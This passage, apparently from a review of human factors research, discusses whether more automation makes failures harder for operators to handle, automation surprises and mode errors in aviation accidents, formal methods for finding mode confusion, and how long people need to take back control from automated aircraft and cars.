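Another objection is that, with only eight crews, a real difference in performance could easily fail to reach significance. The awareness measure drew on more data, because operators gave ratings individually (the statistics in the slides imply 22 of them), whereas each crew produced only one performance per scenario. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size, at .94. A large effect on performance in these scenarios is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

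The operators' own ratings supported Wickens's view: as automation increased, they reported more difficulty with the procedures and less satisfactory cooperation with the software. Jamieson and Skraaning give these ratings little weight because the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies work with automation, thinks experts may recognise that an unexpected event could exceed their capacity, even if they cope at the time. Either explanation is possible. The ratings justify testing the software under greater pressure, but they do not show that performance got worse.

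Wickens and colleagues also point out that Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance. The experiment therefore cannot show whether automation involved a trade-off, though it can still test whether failures became harder to handle.

### What counts as a failure?

The remaining objection, which started a wider dispute, was that the valve had failed while the procedure software kept working. Wickens and colleagues argued that a proper test would make the software unavailable or have it give wrong advice. Software that helps people manage faults might well help more at a higher degree of automation, as long as it works.

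In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that this definition is too narrow. They reviewed three aviation events and distinguished several ways automation can fail. It may lose a function, for instance when its power fails. It may work as designed but receive false data from a sensor or operate in conditions its designers did not foresee. It may also behave in ways its operators cannot see or understand. They put other problems, such as poor training and accidental disconnection, in a separate group.

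The article drew fifteen commentaries in 2024. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, agreed that any loss of support is a failure from the operator's point of view, whichever component caused it. Randall Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thought that human factors specialists should focus on how well the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed. Endsley criticized the experiment as a whole but accepted that a stuck valve was a realistic test.

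On this point, Jamieson and Skraaning have the better argument. The crew lost the software's help, and knowing that the software is technically sound is little use to someone who needs that help. But their experiment tested only one kind of failure, in which the software stopped rather than continuing with a false picture of the plant and misleading the crew. How visible a failure is may matter more than which part has broken, as with the autopilots that Vreuls and colleagues tested.

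Laboratory researchers have also tested a narrow range of failures. When Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from driving experiments into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, 82 involved automation that behaved in an unexpected or hidden way. Only two belonged to the category that includes false sensor data and unforeseen conditions. Endsley objected that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each category. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this in their rejoinder and said they were running simulator experiments to find out.

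Endsley also doubted the Halden result because, she argued, a second stuck valve would hardly have surprised crews who had already seen one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews had not simply learned the solution, since some never discovered it and others took different approaches. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but a crew can expect a fault without knowing how to fix it. Endsley also thought that the crews had no competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning called this "grossly incorrect" because several problems had built up at once.

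As further evidence, Endsley cited 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. She classified 58% of them as involving pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. The cases show that professionals have these problems outside the laboratory, but not that more automation makes failures harder to handle, because there is no comparison with similar failures in less automated aircraft.

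The two sides also disagree about what a null result means. Endsley argues that automation makes trouble more likely, depending on training, displays and other tasks, so a few experiments that find no effect do not refute the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its supporters should revise it if the effect depends on circumstances. Endsley even considers a rise in awareness compatible with her view when people have nothing else to do. That may be right, but if the theory allows awareness to rise or fall, its supporters need to predict which will happen before they see the results.

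### What would settle it?

Jamieson and Skraaning say they would accept evidence from realistic work settings that failures become harder to handle as automation increases. Wickens and colleagues want studies in which the supporting system itself fails. They also want researchers to measure both routine and failure performance, use enough participants, and ask them about the current state of the process. Endsley's criticisms imply that the failure should surprise operators, that they should have other work to do, and that researchers should measure their awareness when it happens. She would still weigh the result against the rest of the evidence.

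A single experiment could meet all these conditions, but it would need many operators. A crew can be surprised by a first failure only once, so each degree of automation needs its own crews. By a standard power calculation, comparing just two degrees would take 26 crews per degree for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations). With crews of three, that is 156 licensed operators, compared with 24 in the Halden experiment. Loft recommends Bayesian statistics, which would at least let researchers measure how strongly a null result supports the absence of an effect.

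Students are easier to recruit than experts, and studies with them can answer some of these questions. In *Novices as models of expert operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) gave students and experts different versions of a nuclear control task and found that the mental demands were comparable. They concluded that students can stand in for experts when researchers look for workload problems, but left automation to future research. Students and experts may still differ in their ability to diagnose a failure, even when their workload is comparable.

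More automation also doesn't always reduce workload. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, students ran a simulated nuclear procedure in which the software either waited for their approval or went ahead unless special circumstances arose. When the software went ahead by itself, the students reported more time pressure (28 versus 19 on a 100-point scale) but responded faster to a secondary task.

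### Applying the results to robot operators

A company that makes its robots more autonomous can expect routine work to improve if the automation is reliable, but it can be less confident about what will happen when a robot fails. The student experiments, including one with a remotely operated robot, give some reason to worry. The Halden experiment does not remove that worry, because its result for nuclear operators may not apply to robot operators, even if both are called experts. Nuclear operators work in crews and practise in simulators, while a robot operator may work alone after a few weeks of training.

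It may also be unclear which of two robots is more automated. For example, the ranking used in the meta-analysis cannot order an arm that decides by itself whether a nut is loose and an arm that only suggests what to do next. The first has more authority, but the second automates a later stage of the task. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty with real control systems when they tried to rank six nuclear scenarios by how often and how long automatic devices were active. They could produce almost any order by changing the formula.

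The company would learn more from testing its own operators with both versions of the robot. The test should include failures where the robot stops and asks for help, and failures where it continues with a wrong estimate of its position. Each operator's first unexpected failure is the most informative, because responses to later ones reflect what the operator learned from it. Even if a test with eight operators finds no difference between the versions, the company should not assume that operators can reliably back up the more autonomous one.

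## Why does automation surprise trained operators?

Automation that works as designed can still surprise the people who supervise it. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft began its descent in the right place but descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. The autopilot stayed on until the impact, and the pilots said nothing on the cockpit voice recording about the aircraft behaving oddly.

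### Two meanings for one number

Depending on the mode, pilots set a descent on the A320's autopilot panel as either a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees. The same knob set both numbers and the same window displayed them, so 3,300 feet per minute, shown as 33, differed from 3.3 degrees by little more than a decimal point. In his briefing, the captain had announced a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed.

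A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it interprets a given input. A mode error is an action that suits the mode the operator believes is active but not the actual mode. If the captain dialled 33 thinking the autopilot would treat it as an angle, he made a mode error.

The way the crew were steering made this error easier to make. One button switched the autopilot between two pairs of modes: heading with vertical speed, and track with flight-path angle. The air traffic controller had been giving the crew headings to fly, so they were using heading mode, which was paired with vertical speed. To descend at a set angle, the captain had to remember to press the button before starting down.

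The investigators were almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, but they could not determine why it received a command for 3,300 feet per minute. They left three possible explanations open.

| Explanation | What the captain believed | The commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| He forgot to change mode, or pressed the wrong button | The autopilot was in angle mode | Quite probable |
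| He dialled the number from his briefing without thinking of its unit | The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode | Quite probable |
| The panel had a fault | He had made the right settings | Not very probable |

Only the first explanation is strictly a mode error. In the second, the captain knew the mode but dialled a remembered number that belonged to the other mode. Both depend on a panel that accepts nearly the same digits for two very different commands. Investigators knew of one panel fault that had sent a wrong value to the autopilot. It happened eight months after the crash, and A320s had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992.

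The crew also did not correct the descent, although they had roughly three quarters of a minute between 5,000 feet and the mountain. The report's chapter on the *Direct Causes of the Accident* lists several reasons, in no order of importance. The pilots hardly spoke to each other and skipped many of the required call-outs and height checks. A late change of plan left them with a lot to do at once, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway. The display did little to draw attention to a wrong setting. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have given them a last chance to correct the descent.

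The commission estimated from incident reports that about once in 100,000 flying hours, a crew makes this kind of error and doesn't notice it for some time. It warned that such reports always underestimate how often something happens.

### Testing what pilots know

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, used a survey, observations and a simulator experiment to study how airline pilots work with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300 (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993).

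For the survey, they asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them and features they did not understand. They received 135 replies. These were the most common subjects:

| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| The computer rejected an entry | 54 |
| How the vertical navigation mode calculates and flies a descent | 38 |
| The system changed mode without a command | 28 |
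| Rarely used features | 14 |
| Switching between the vertical navigation mode and the descent modes on the autopilot panel | 11 |
| Odd or abrupt pitch commands from the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer | 11 |
| Which target value the system is following | 10 |
| Too many methods for the same task | 10 |
| A new value on one page does not carry over to another | 9 |

Many of the entries were rejected because the airline was using three versions of the software, which required different formats. The vertical navigation mode, which flies a programmed climb or descent, caused subtler problems. In one report, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft did not descend, and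 its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out what was wrong. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to do so. The counts therefore show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews who were learning to fly the aircraft. The crews learned the standard procedures within a few sessions, and after that their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the modes worked together. A pilot could often describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge to a take-off that went wrong.

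Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had regular experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. The flight included situations designed to reveal gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and the researchers asked questions when the pilots were not busy. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the group did much worse in unusual situations.

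- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots:** sixteen pilots described pulling back the throttles and braking but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed, it would have pushed the throttles forward again.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid another aircraft:** three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and 14 suggested at least one that would not have worked.
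- **Losing the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway:** some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had disappeared.
- **Climbing too steeply in vertical-speed mode:** the system then changes to another mode to protect the aircraft's speed. None of the six trainees knew this, and neither did five of the 14 experienced pilots.

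One pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work for years using a few familiar methods, so they may never encounter the situations that would reveal what they have misunderstood about the automation.

Sarter and Woods chose situations that earlier pilots had found difficult, so these results do not measure how often pilots get into trouble on real flights. Several results also come from what pilots said they would do. Two of the pilots who were unsure about the automatic throttle said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The experiment does show that qualified pilots can fly routine flights well while misunderstanding parts of the system that matter in an emergency.

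Sarter and Woods later studied the A320, which does more by itself than the 737-300. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises and ran a full simulation of a flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots more often intervened late, or not at all, in something the automation was doing. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the aircraft's systems acted more independently and affected each other more. When a machine carries out long sequences by itself, harm can result even if an operator with the wrong mode in mind does nothing, whereas on a simple machine the operator has to do something before any harm results.

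### Why the machine is hard to follow

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude that automation is most likely to surprise its users when three conditions coincide: it acts without having just received a command, its users only partly understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Automatic mode changes are often useful. An autopilot climbing to a set altitude has to stop climbing when it gets there, and one that let the aircraft fly too slowly would be dangerous. But the pilot then has to keep track of changes that nobody in the cockpit ordered. A pilot who doesn't know when to expect a change, and so when to look at the display, would have to watch it all the time to avoid missing one.

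Operators find it even harder to keep track of automation when the effect of an input depends on what happened earlier. Sarter and Woods give the example of an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Its autopilot had a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. A pilot could select this mode directly, but could also trigger it by choosing a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous target. At Bangalore, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target when the pilot set a lower one, and the autopilot switched to open descent. Sarter and Woods infer that he did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, so he had no reason to expect the change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

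Pilots can usually find out which mode is active, because the cockpit displays it as a short code. But Woods and Sarter argue that information on a display is not necessarily easy to take in at a glance. In their studies, crews generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the codes. By then, they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that emphasise changes and predict what the automation will do next, as the moving map already does for the aircraft's route.

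Reports by airline crews also suggest that operators often discover problems late. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 surprises that crews reported to the American aviation safety reporting system in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed, course or height had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

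Trippe and Mauro also looked for what had led to the surprise, and could identify it in 213 cases. In 66% of these, the pilots had made a mistake in operating the automation. Most of these mistakes happened while the pilots were responding to something else, which was an instruction from air traffic control in 52% of the cases and an equipment problem in 20%. A count of pilot errors is therefore little help in deciding whether to change the training, the displays or the controllers' procedures. Trippe and Mauro recommend working on all three.

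Only ten of the 234 crews said that an unexpected mode change surprised them, but more of the surprises may have begun with a misunderstood mode. The researchers classified each event by what the crew noticed, so if a mode changed unseen and the aircraft then missed its altitude, they would have counted the event as an altitude deviation.

More experience does not necessarily fill the gaps in pilots' understanding. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprising events from short descriptions. They analyzed answers from 178 pilots, each of whom had received three of the five descriptions. When an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway's radio beam, a problem that would be the same for a pilot flying by hand, 83% of pilots gave only correct explanations. That share fell to 49% when an aircraft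 failed to stop at a newly chosen altitude because it had already begun to settle at the old one, and to 21% when an aircraft missed the altitudes in a programmed descent.

Pilots' success on the written questions was not related to their rank, flying hours, years of flying or source of training. This is evidence against the idea that pilots eventually learn the automation by using it. But they had no display to consult, and some of the events they were asked about may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. They might do better in their own cockpit, if they had time to look at the displays.

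### How often do surprises happen?

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used questionnaire responses from 200 pilots, mostly recruited through the Dutch pilots' association and websites. The pilots answered questions about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The researchers estimate that each pilot has about three such experiences a year, or roughly one per hundred flights, since the pilots typically flew 28 flights a month.

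Most surprises were harmless. In 90% of cases, the aircraft did not get into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. These figures are rough because they rely on memory and because pilots interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. They also leave out misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

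The survey was also meant to test two explanations of why surprises occur. The first is that people are complacent and trust the automation too much. The second is that they interpret what they see in terms of what they expect, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker conclude that their data fit the second. In 59% of cases, the surprise had not reduced the pilot's trust at all, and 89% of pilots had noticed the problem themselves. Only 12% named too much trust or complacency as a cause.

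This conclusion is weaker than it appears from the numbers. A pilot who remembers being surprised will usually be the person who noticed the misunderstanding, whatever its cause. Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, or may not know that they were. Most importantly, 63% of pilots named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker take this to mean that the pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. That may often be true, but the survey did not check whether anything had failed, and only 19% of pilots named a lack of knowledge themselves. Dekker, working with Hollnagel, had also criticised the idea of complacency long before this survey.

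In the reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of cases, and in 69% of cases where the aircraft left its course. But no pilot in the Dutch survey said that a controller had discovered the surprise. Both results may be accurate for the events they cover, because crews have more reason to report an event after a controller has pointed it out.

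### Automation that the crew did not know about

The pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies had at least heard of the system that surprised them. In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had to deal with software they did not know existed. The software, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous generation of 737. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

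Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crew's confusion began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side was giving false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. At liftoff, the captain's control column started shaking to warn him that the aircraft was about to stall. Other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed. The crew had to work out which side was correct while the shaking, the most alarming warning in the cockpit, continued.

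When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS could activate, and the false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered each push with a switch on his control column. After 21 activations, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning what he had been doing. The first officer did not counter the pushes enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Pilots of the 737 could normally stop an unwanted movement of the stabiliser by pulling the control column the other way, for example by pulling back when the autopilot was pushing the nose down. But MCAS was designed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so its designers made that protection switch off whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling back would help. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism, meaning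 that the machine follows fixed rules but its user sees the same action have different effects and cannot tell why.

They classify this as a mode error. That stretches the term, because the Lion Air pilots could not confuse two modes if they did not know the second existed. But the mismatch is similar, and harder to correct because they had no reason to look for a second mode. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019, supposedly did know about MCAS and how to disable it. Telling crews about a system is clearly necessary, but it may not be enough if they have to recognise its behaviour under severe stress and among several other warnings.

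### Finding mode confusion before anyone uses the machine

Barshi and colleagues argue that designers could have found the control column problem on paper by writing down how the machine behaves and what its users believe about it, then looking for places where the two differ. Asaf Degani, a co-author, had developed a formal version of this method with Michael Heymann in the early 2000s.

The machine model lists the machine's modes and the rules for moving between them. The user model does the same for what a user believes, based on the manual, the training and the display. The designer runs both models on the same inputs. If the machine is in mode *m* and the user believes it is in mode *u*, an input *a* leads to a new pair:

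(*m*, *u*) → (*M*(*m*, *a*), *U*(*u*, *a*))

*M* stands for the machine's rules and *U* for the rules the user has in mind. The designer starts with a matching pair of states, *m* for the machine and *u* for what the user believes, and tries every possible input. The designer then does the same for each new pair until no new pairs appear. Any pair in which *m* and *u* differ is a possible mode confusion.

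A hypothetical electric wheelchair has two modes. In guarded mode, it stops before it hits anything. In direct mode, it goes wherever the user points the joystick, so the user can pull up close to a table. A button switches between the modes. As a precaution, the designers also made the chair return to guarded mode if nobody touches the joystick for 30 seconds. The user knows about the button but not about this automatic switch.

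| Input | Actual mode | Mode the user believes is active | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user switches the chair on | Guarded | Guarded | Yes |
| The user presses the button to approach a table | Direct | Direct | Yes |
| The user eats lunch for 30 seconds or more | Guarded | Direct | No |
| The user presses the button before leaving | Direct | Guarded | No |
| The user drives towards a wall, expecting the chair to stop | Direct: the chair hits the wall | Guarded | No |

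After lunch, the chair is already in the safer mode, and nothing bad would happen if the user drove away. But the user tries to switch the protection on and turns it off instead, which makes the chair dangerous.

The designers could use the same method to compare fixes. If they replaced the button with two, one for each mode, the dangerous combination could no longer occur, because pressing "guarded" would always produce guarded mode. The user could still believe that the chair is in direct mode when it has returned to guarded mode, and would be annoyed when it stopped short of the table. A beep when the chair changes mode by itself would also help, as long as the user hears it and knows what it means.

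This example has only four possible pairs, so it is easy to check by hand. A machine with 20 independent on-off settings has about a million possible states. Designers of such machines can use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports the steps leading to any that break a given rule.

In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied a model checker to part of the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In his user model, the pilot expects an autopilot that is set to level off at an altitude to do so. In the real autopilot, changing the rate of climb after the aircraft had begun to level off cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft continued to climb. The checker found this sequence. A crew in a simulator study had already run into the same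 problem, and Rushby built his model with that case in mind. His result therefore shows that a checker can find a real surprise automatically, but not how many unknown ones it would find in a new design.

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen applied a similar approach to a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2005), they limited the comparison to behaviour that matters for safety, since a user does not need to know everything the chair does internally. They also classified confusions by cause, such as failing to notice an event or having learned a rule wrongly. A clearer signal would help a user who missed the event, but would do little for one who misunderstands the signal.

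### What the method can miss

The results depend on how accurately the user model reflects what users believe. Designers can derive a model from the manual, but actual users may have forgotten parts of it or developed their own theories. Mauro and colleagues found that pilots' explanations varied widely in ways that experience and training did not account for. A design that wouldn't confuse someone who understood and remembered the whole manual may still confuse many actual users. Designers could interview users and check the design against several common user models, including mistaken ones.

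The method is also better at finding disagreements about rules than at finding slips. It could reveal that an A320 pilot might dial an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. But if the captain at Strasbourg knew the mode and dialled a remembered number without thinking, the two models would have matched on the mode, and the method would have missed the error unless the designer had included the possibility of entering the wrong kind of number. Similarly, a model of the 737 MAX would reveal the danger of a false sensor reading only if somebody had included one.

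A model checker can show that a confusion is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the user would recover. Checking a large system may produce a long list of disagreements, most of them harmless, so designers still have to decide which ones matter and test them with people. Simulator studies like Sarter and Woods's can help by showing which displays people notice and how long they take to understand a problem.

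The method is harder to apply to a robot whose controller has learned its behaviour from data. Designers write an autopilot's list of modes, so they can predict what a system like MCAS will do even when the pilot cannot. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may have no such list. It may still behave as if it had modes, such as moving cautiously in some situations and quickly in others, but nobody has specified when it switches between them.

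Even so, such a robot usually has some conventional software around the learned part. This software may determine when the robot starts and stops, its maximum speed, and what happens when a person touches the controls. Designers can check these rules in the same way as the wheelchair's. For the learned part, they could record many examples of its behaviour and try to summarise them as a small set of modes, but the summary could miss behaviour absent from the examples. A more direct test is to show users a situation, ask what they think the robot will do, and compare their answers with what it does. This can reveal common misunderstandings, but unlike an exhaustive search of a model, it cannot rule out others.

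## How long does a person need to take back control?

People usually put their hands on the controls within a few seconds of a takeover request. Regaining steady control takes much longer, and some people never work out what has gone wrong. The pilots of Air France flight 447, for example, took over almost at once, but their aircraft crashed into the sea less than five minutes later.

### Air France 447

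On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded.

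The flight computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft starts to roll to the right. The flying pilot says "I have the controls", corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. |
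| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, very briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 13 to 20 seconds | He reads out messages from the display in a disorganised way. |
| After 20 seconds | He notices that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again. |
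| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives. |

The pilots did not have to do much at first. The BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds with no one touching the controls, and the aircraft rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The flying pilot's first response was to climb, which traded speed for height until the wings could no longer support the aircraft. In effect, the climb used up the time the crew needed to understand the problem.

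The BEA attributes the size of the pilot's first movements partly to startle. He was already uneasy about the weather, it was dark, and the alarm came without warning. It is less certain why he went on pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the autopilot disconnected. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said he had that impression and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

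The displays made the problem hard to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message on the screen showed this. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and was indicating a slight climb when the long warning began. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. Later in the descent, lowering the nose could make those readings valid again and restart the warning. On at least two occasions, the flying pilot seems to have reacted by pulling up, which silenced it.

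Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages they saw that night. They had practised approaching a stall at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so the problem was a lack of training rather than skill lost through disuse.

Other crews had struggled to understand the same failure. The BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine of the cases. The BEA found no sign that any of the crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, because the crews either descended or kept roughly the same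 attitude.

The BEA had both recordings and crew reports for only these 13 cases, so they do not show how often such an event ends badly. It left out a case from 2003 because there was no crew report. In that case, both pilots of a TAM airliner pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, as the Air France pilot did, but pushed it down strongly when the stall warning sounded. The plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

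### The steps of a takeover

A single "takeover time" does not distinguish between reaching for the controls and being able to use them well, so it helps to divide a takeover into six steps.

| Step | A driver reading in an automated car | The crew of Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears a tone | Heard the alarm at once |
| Look back | Looks up from the page to the road | Were already facing the instruments |
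| Get hands and feet in place | Grips the wheel and finds the pedals | Took the controls almost immediately |
| Understand the situation | Sees a crashed car ahead and checks for traffic behind | Reported the loss of speed readings after 11 seconds, but never identified the stall |
| Choose an action | Decides to brake or change lanes | Never started the procedure for unreliable airspeed |
| Steer steadily | Holds the car in the new lane without weaving | Had the roll under control after about 44 seconds, then lost it again |

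People do not always complete these steps in order. To gain time, a driver may brake before understanding the situation, which is sensible if nobody is close behind. But a pilot who pulls the nose up before understanding the situation may make it worse.

Most driving experiments measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. This measure suits drivers whose main problem is that they are looking at something else. It is less useful when the supervisor is attentive but doesn't know why the automation has stopped. The two Air France co-pilots, for example, had changed course to avoid bad weather only two minutes before the alarm, and their takeover would count as very successful by this measure.

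### Five seconds or seven?

In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator to find out how drivers use a short time budget for taking back control. The simulated car drove itself at 120 kilometres an hour on a three-lane motorway while the participants worked on a visually demanding task. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it issued a takeover request.

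After about 14 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a crash ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. Half the participants had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. A separate group drove the whole route by hand and came upon the same crash without a tone.

| Average | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
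|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after automated driving | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after automated driving | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds to take over started braking about one second later and steering about 1.4 seconds later, and kept the rest of the extra time for the manoeuvre. A slower response is not necessarily worse, because the driver may have spent the time looking.

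Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds with the shorter time budget and 0.9 seconds with the longer one. Their hands reached the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. A company that measured only these first steps might wrongly conclude that two seconds is enough to take back control.

Drivers who took over from automation manoeuvred much more roughly than people who had been driving by hand. Peak acceleration measures how hard a driver brakes or swerves, and high values bring the tyres close to the limit of their grip. Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had more time left when they first acted than manual drivers who saw the crash only five seconds ahead, but their peak acceleration was still about twice as high. With the shorter warning, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

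Few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. This did no harm because the researchers had kept the middle lane empty, but several apparently successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if there had been a vehicle in the blind spot.

The comparison with manual driving is fairly convincing, even though the groups were small. Gold and colleagues analysed 28 automated and 13 manual drives, and only five people in the manual group had the shorter time budget. The evidence that a budget of seven seconds led to gentler manoeuvres than one of five is much weaker, because the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

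### When does steering become steady?

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers behaved after taking over from a simulated car's automation. The automation switched off at regular intervals in one condition, and when the driver had looked away from the road for too long in the other. According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British project on driverless cars, the main result was that drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds, or more than a kilometre of travel, to stabilise their position in the lane.

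The drivers were not necessarily out of control for 40 seconds, since weaving slightly within a lane can be quite safe on an empty road. But a driver who has to avoid an obstacle ten seconds after taking over may still be steering less precisely than usual.

The drivers' gaze was steadier, and more often on the road ahead, when the automation switched off at regular intervals. They may have benefited from knowing when to expect the change. But in the other condition, the automation was set to switch off when drivers were looking away, so the effect of a predictable takeover cannot be separated from the effect of paying attention.

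The time needed also depends on what the driver has to do. In the simulator study *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) gave 38 drivers six takeovers each. In half of them, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and in the other half, a stationary or crashed car blocked the left lane. Before the takeover request, the drivers did a spoken memory task, had a conversation or had no extra task.

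Drivers took about 15 seconds on average to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to deal with the car, and they braked harder for the pedestrian. These times run from when the driver first touched a control until the driver came to a halt, changed lanes or passed the hazard, so they leave out noticing the request and looking back at the road. They also include handling the hazard itself, so they do not measure how long people needed to recover their driving ability. Waiting for a moving person may simply take longer than driving round a stationary car.

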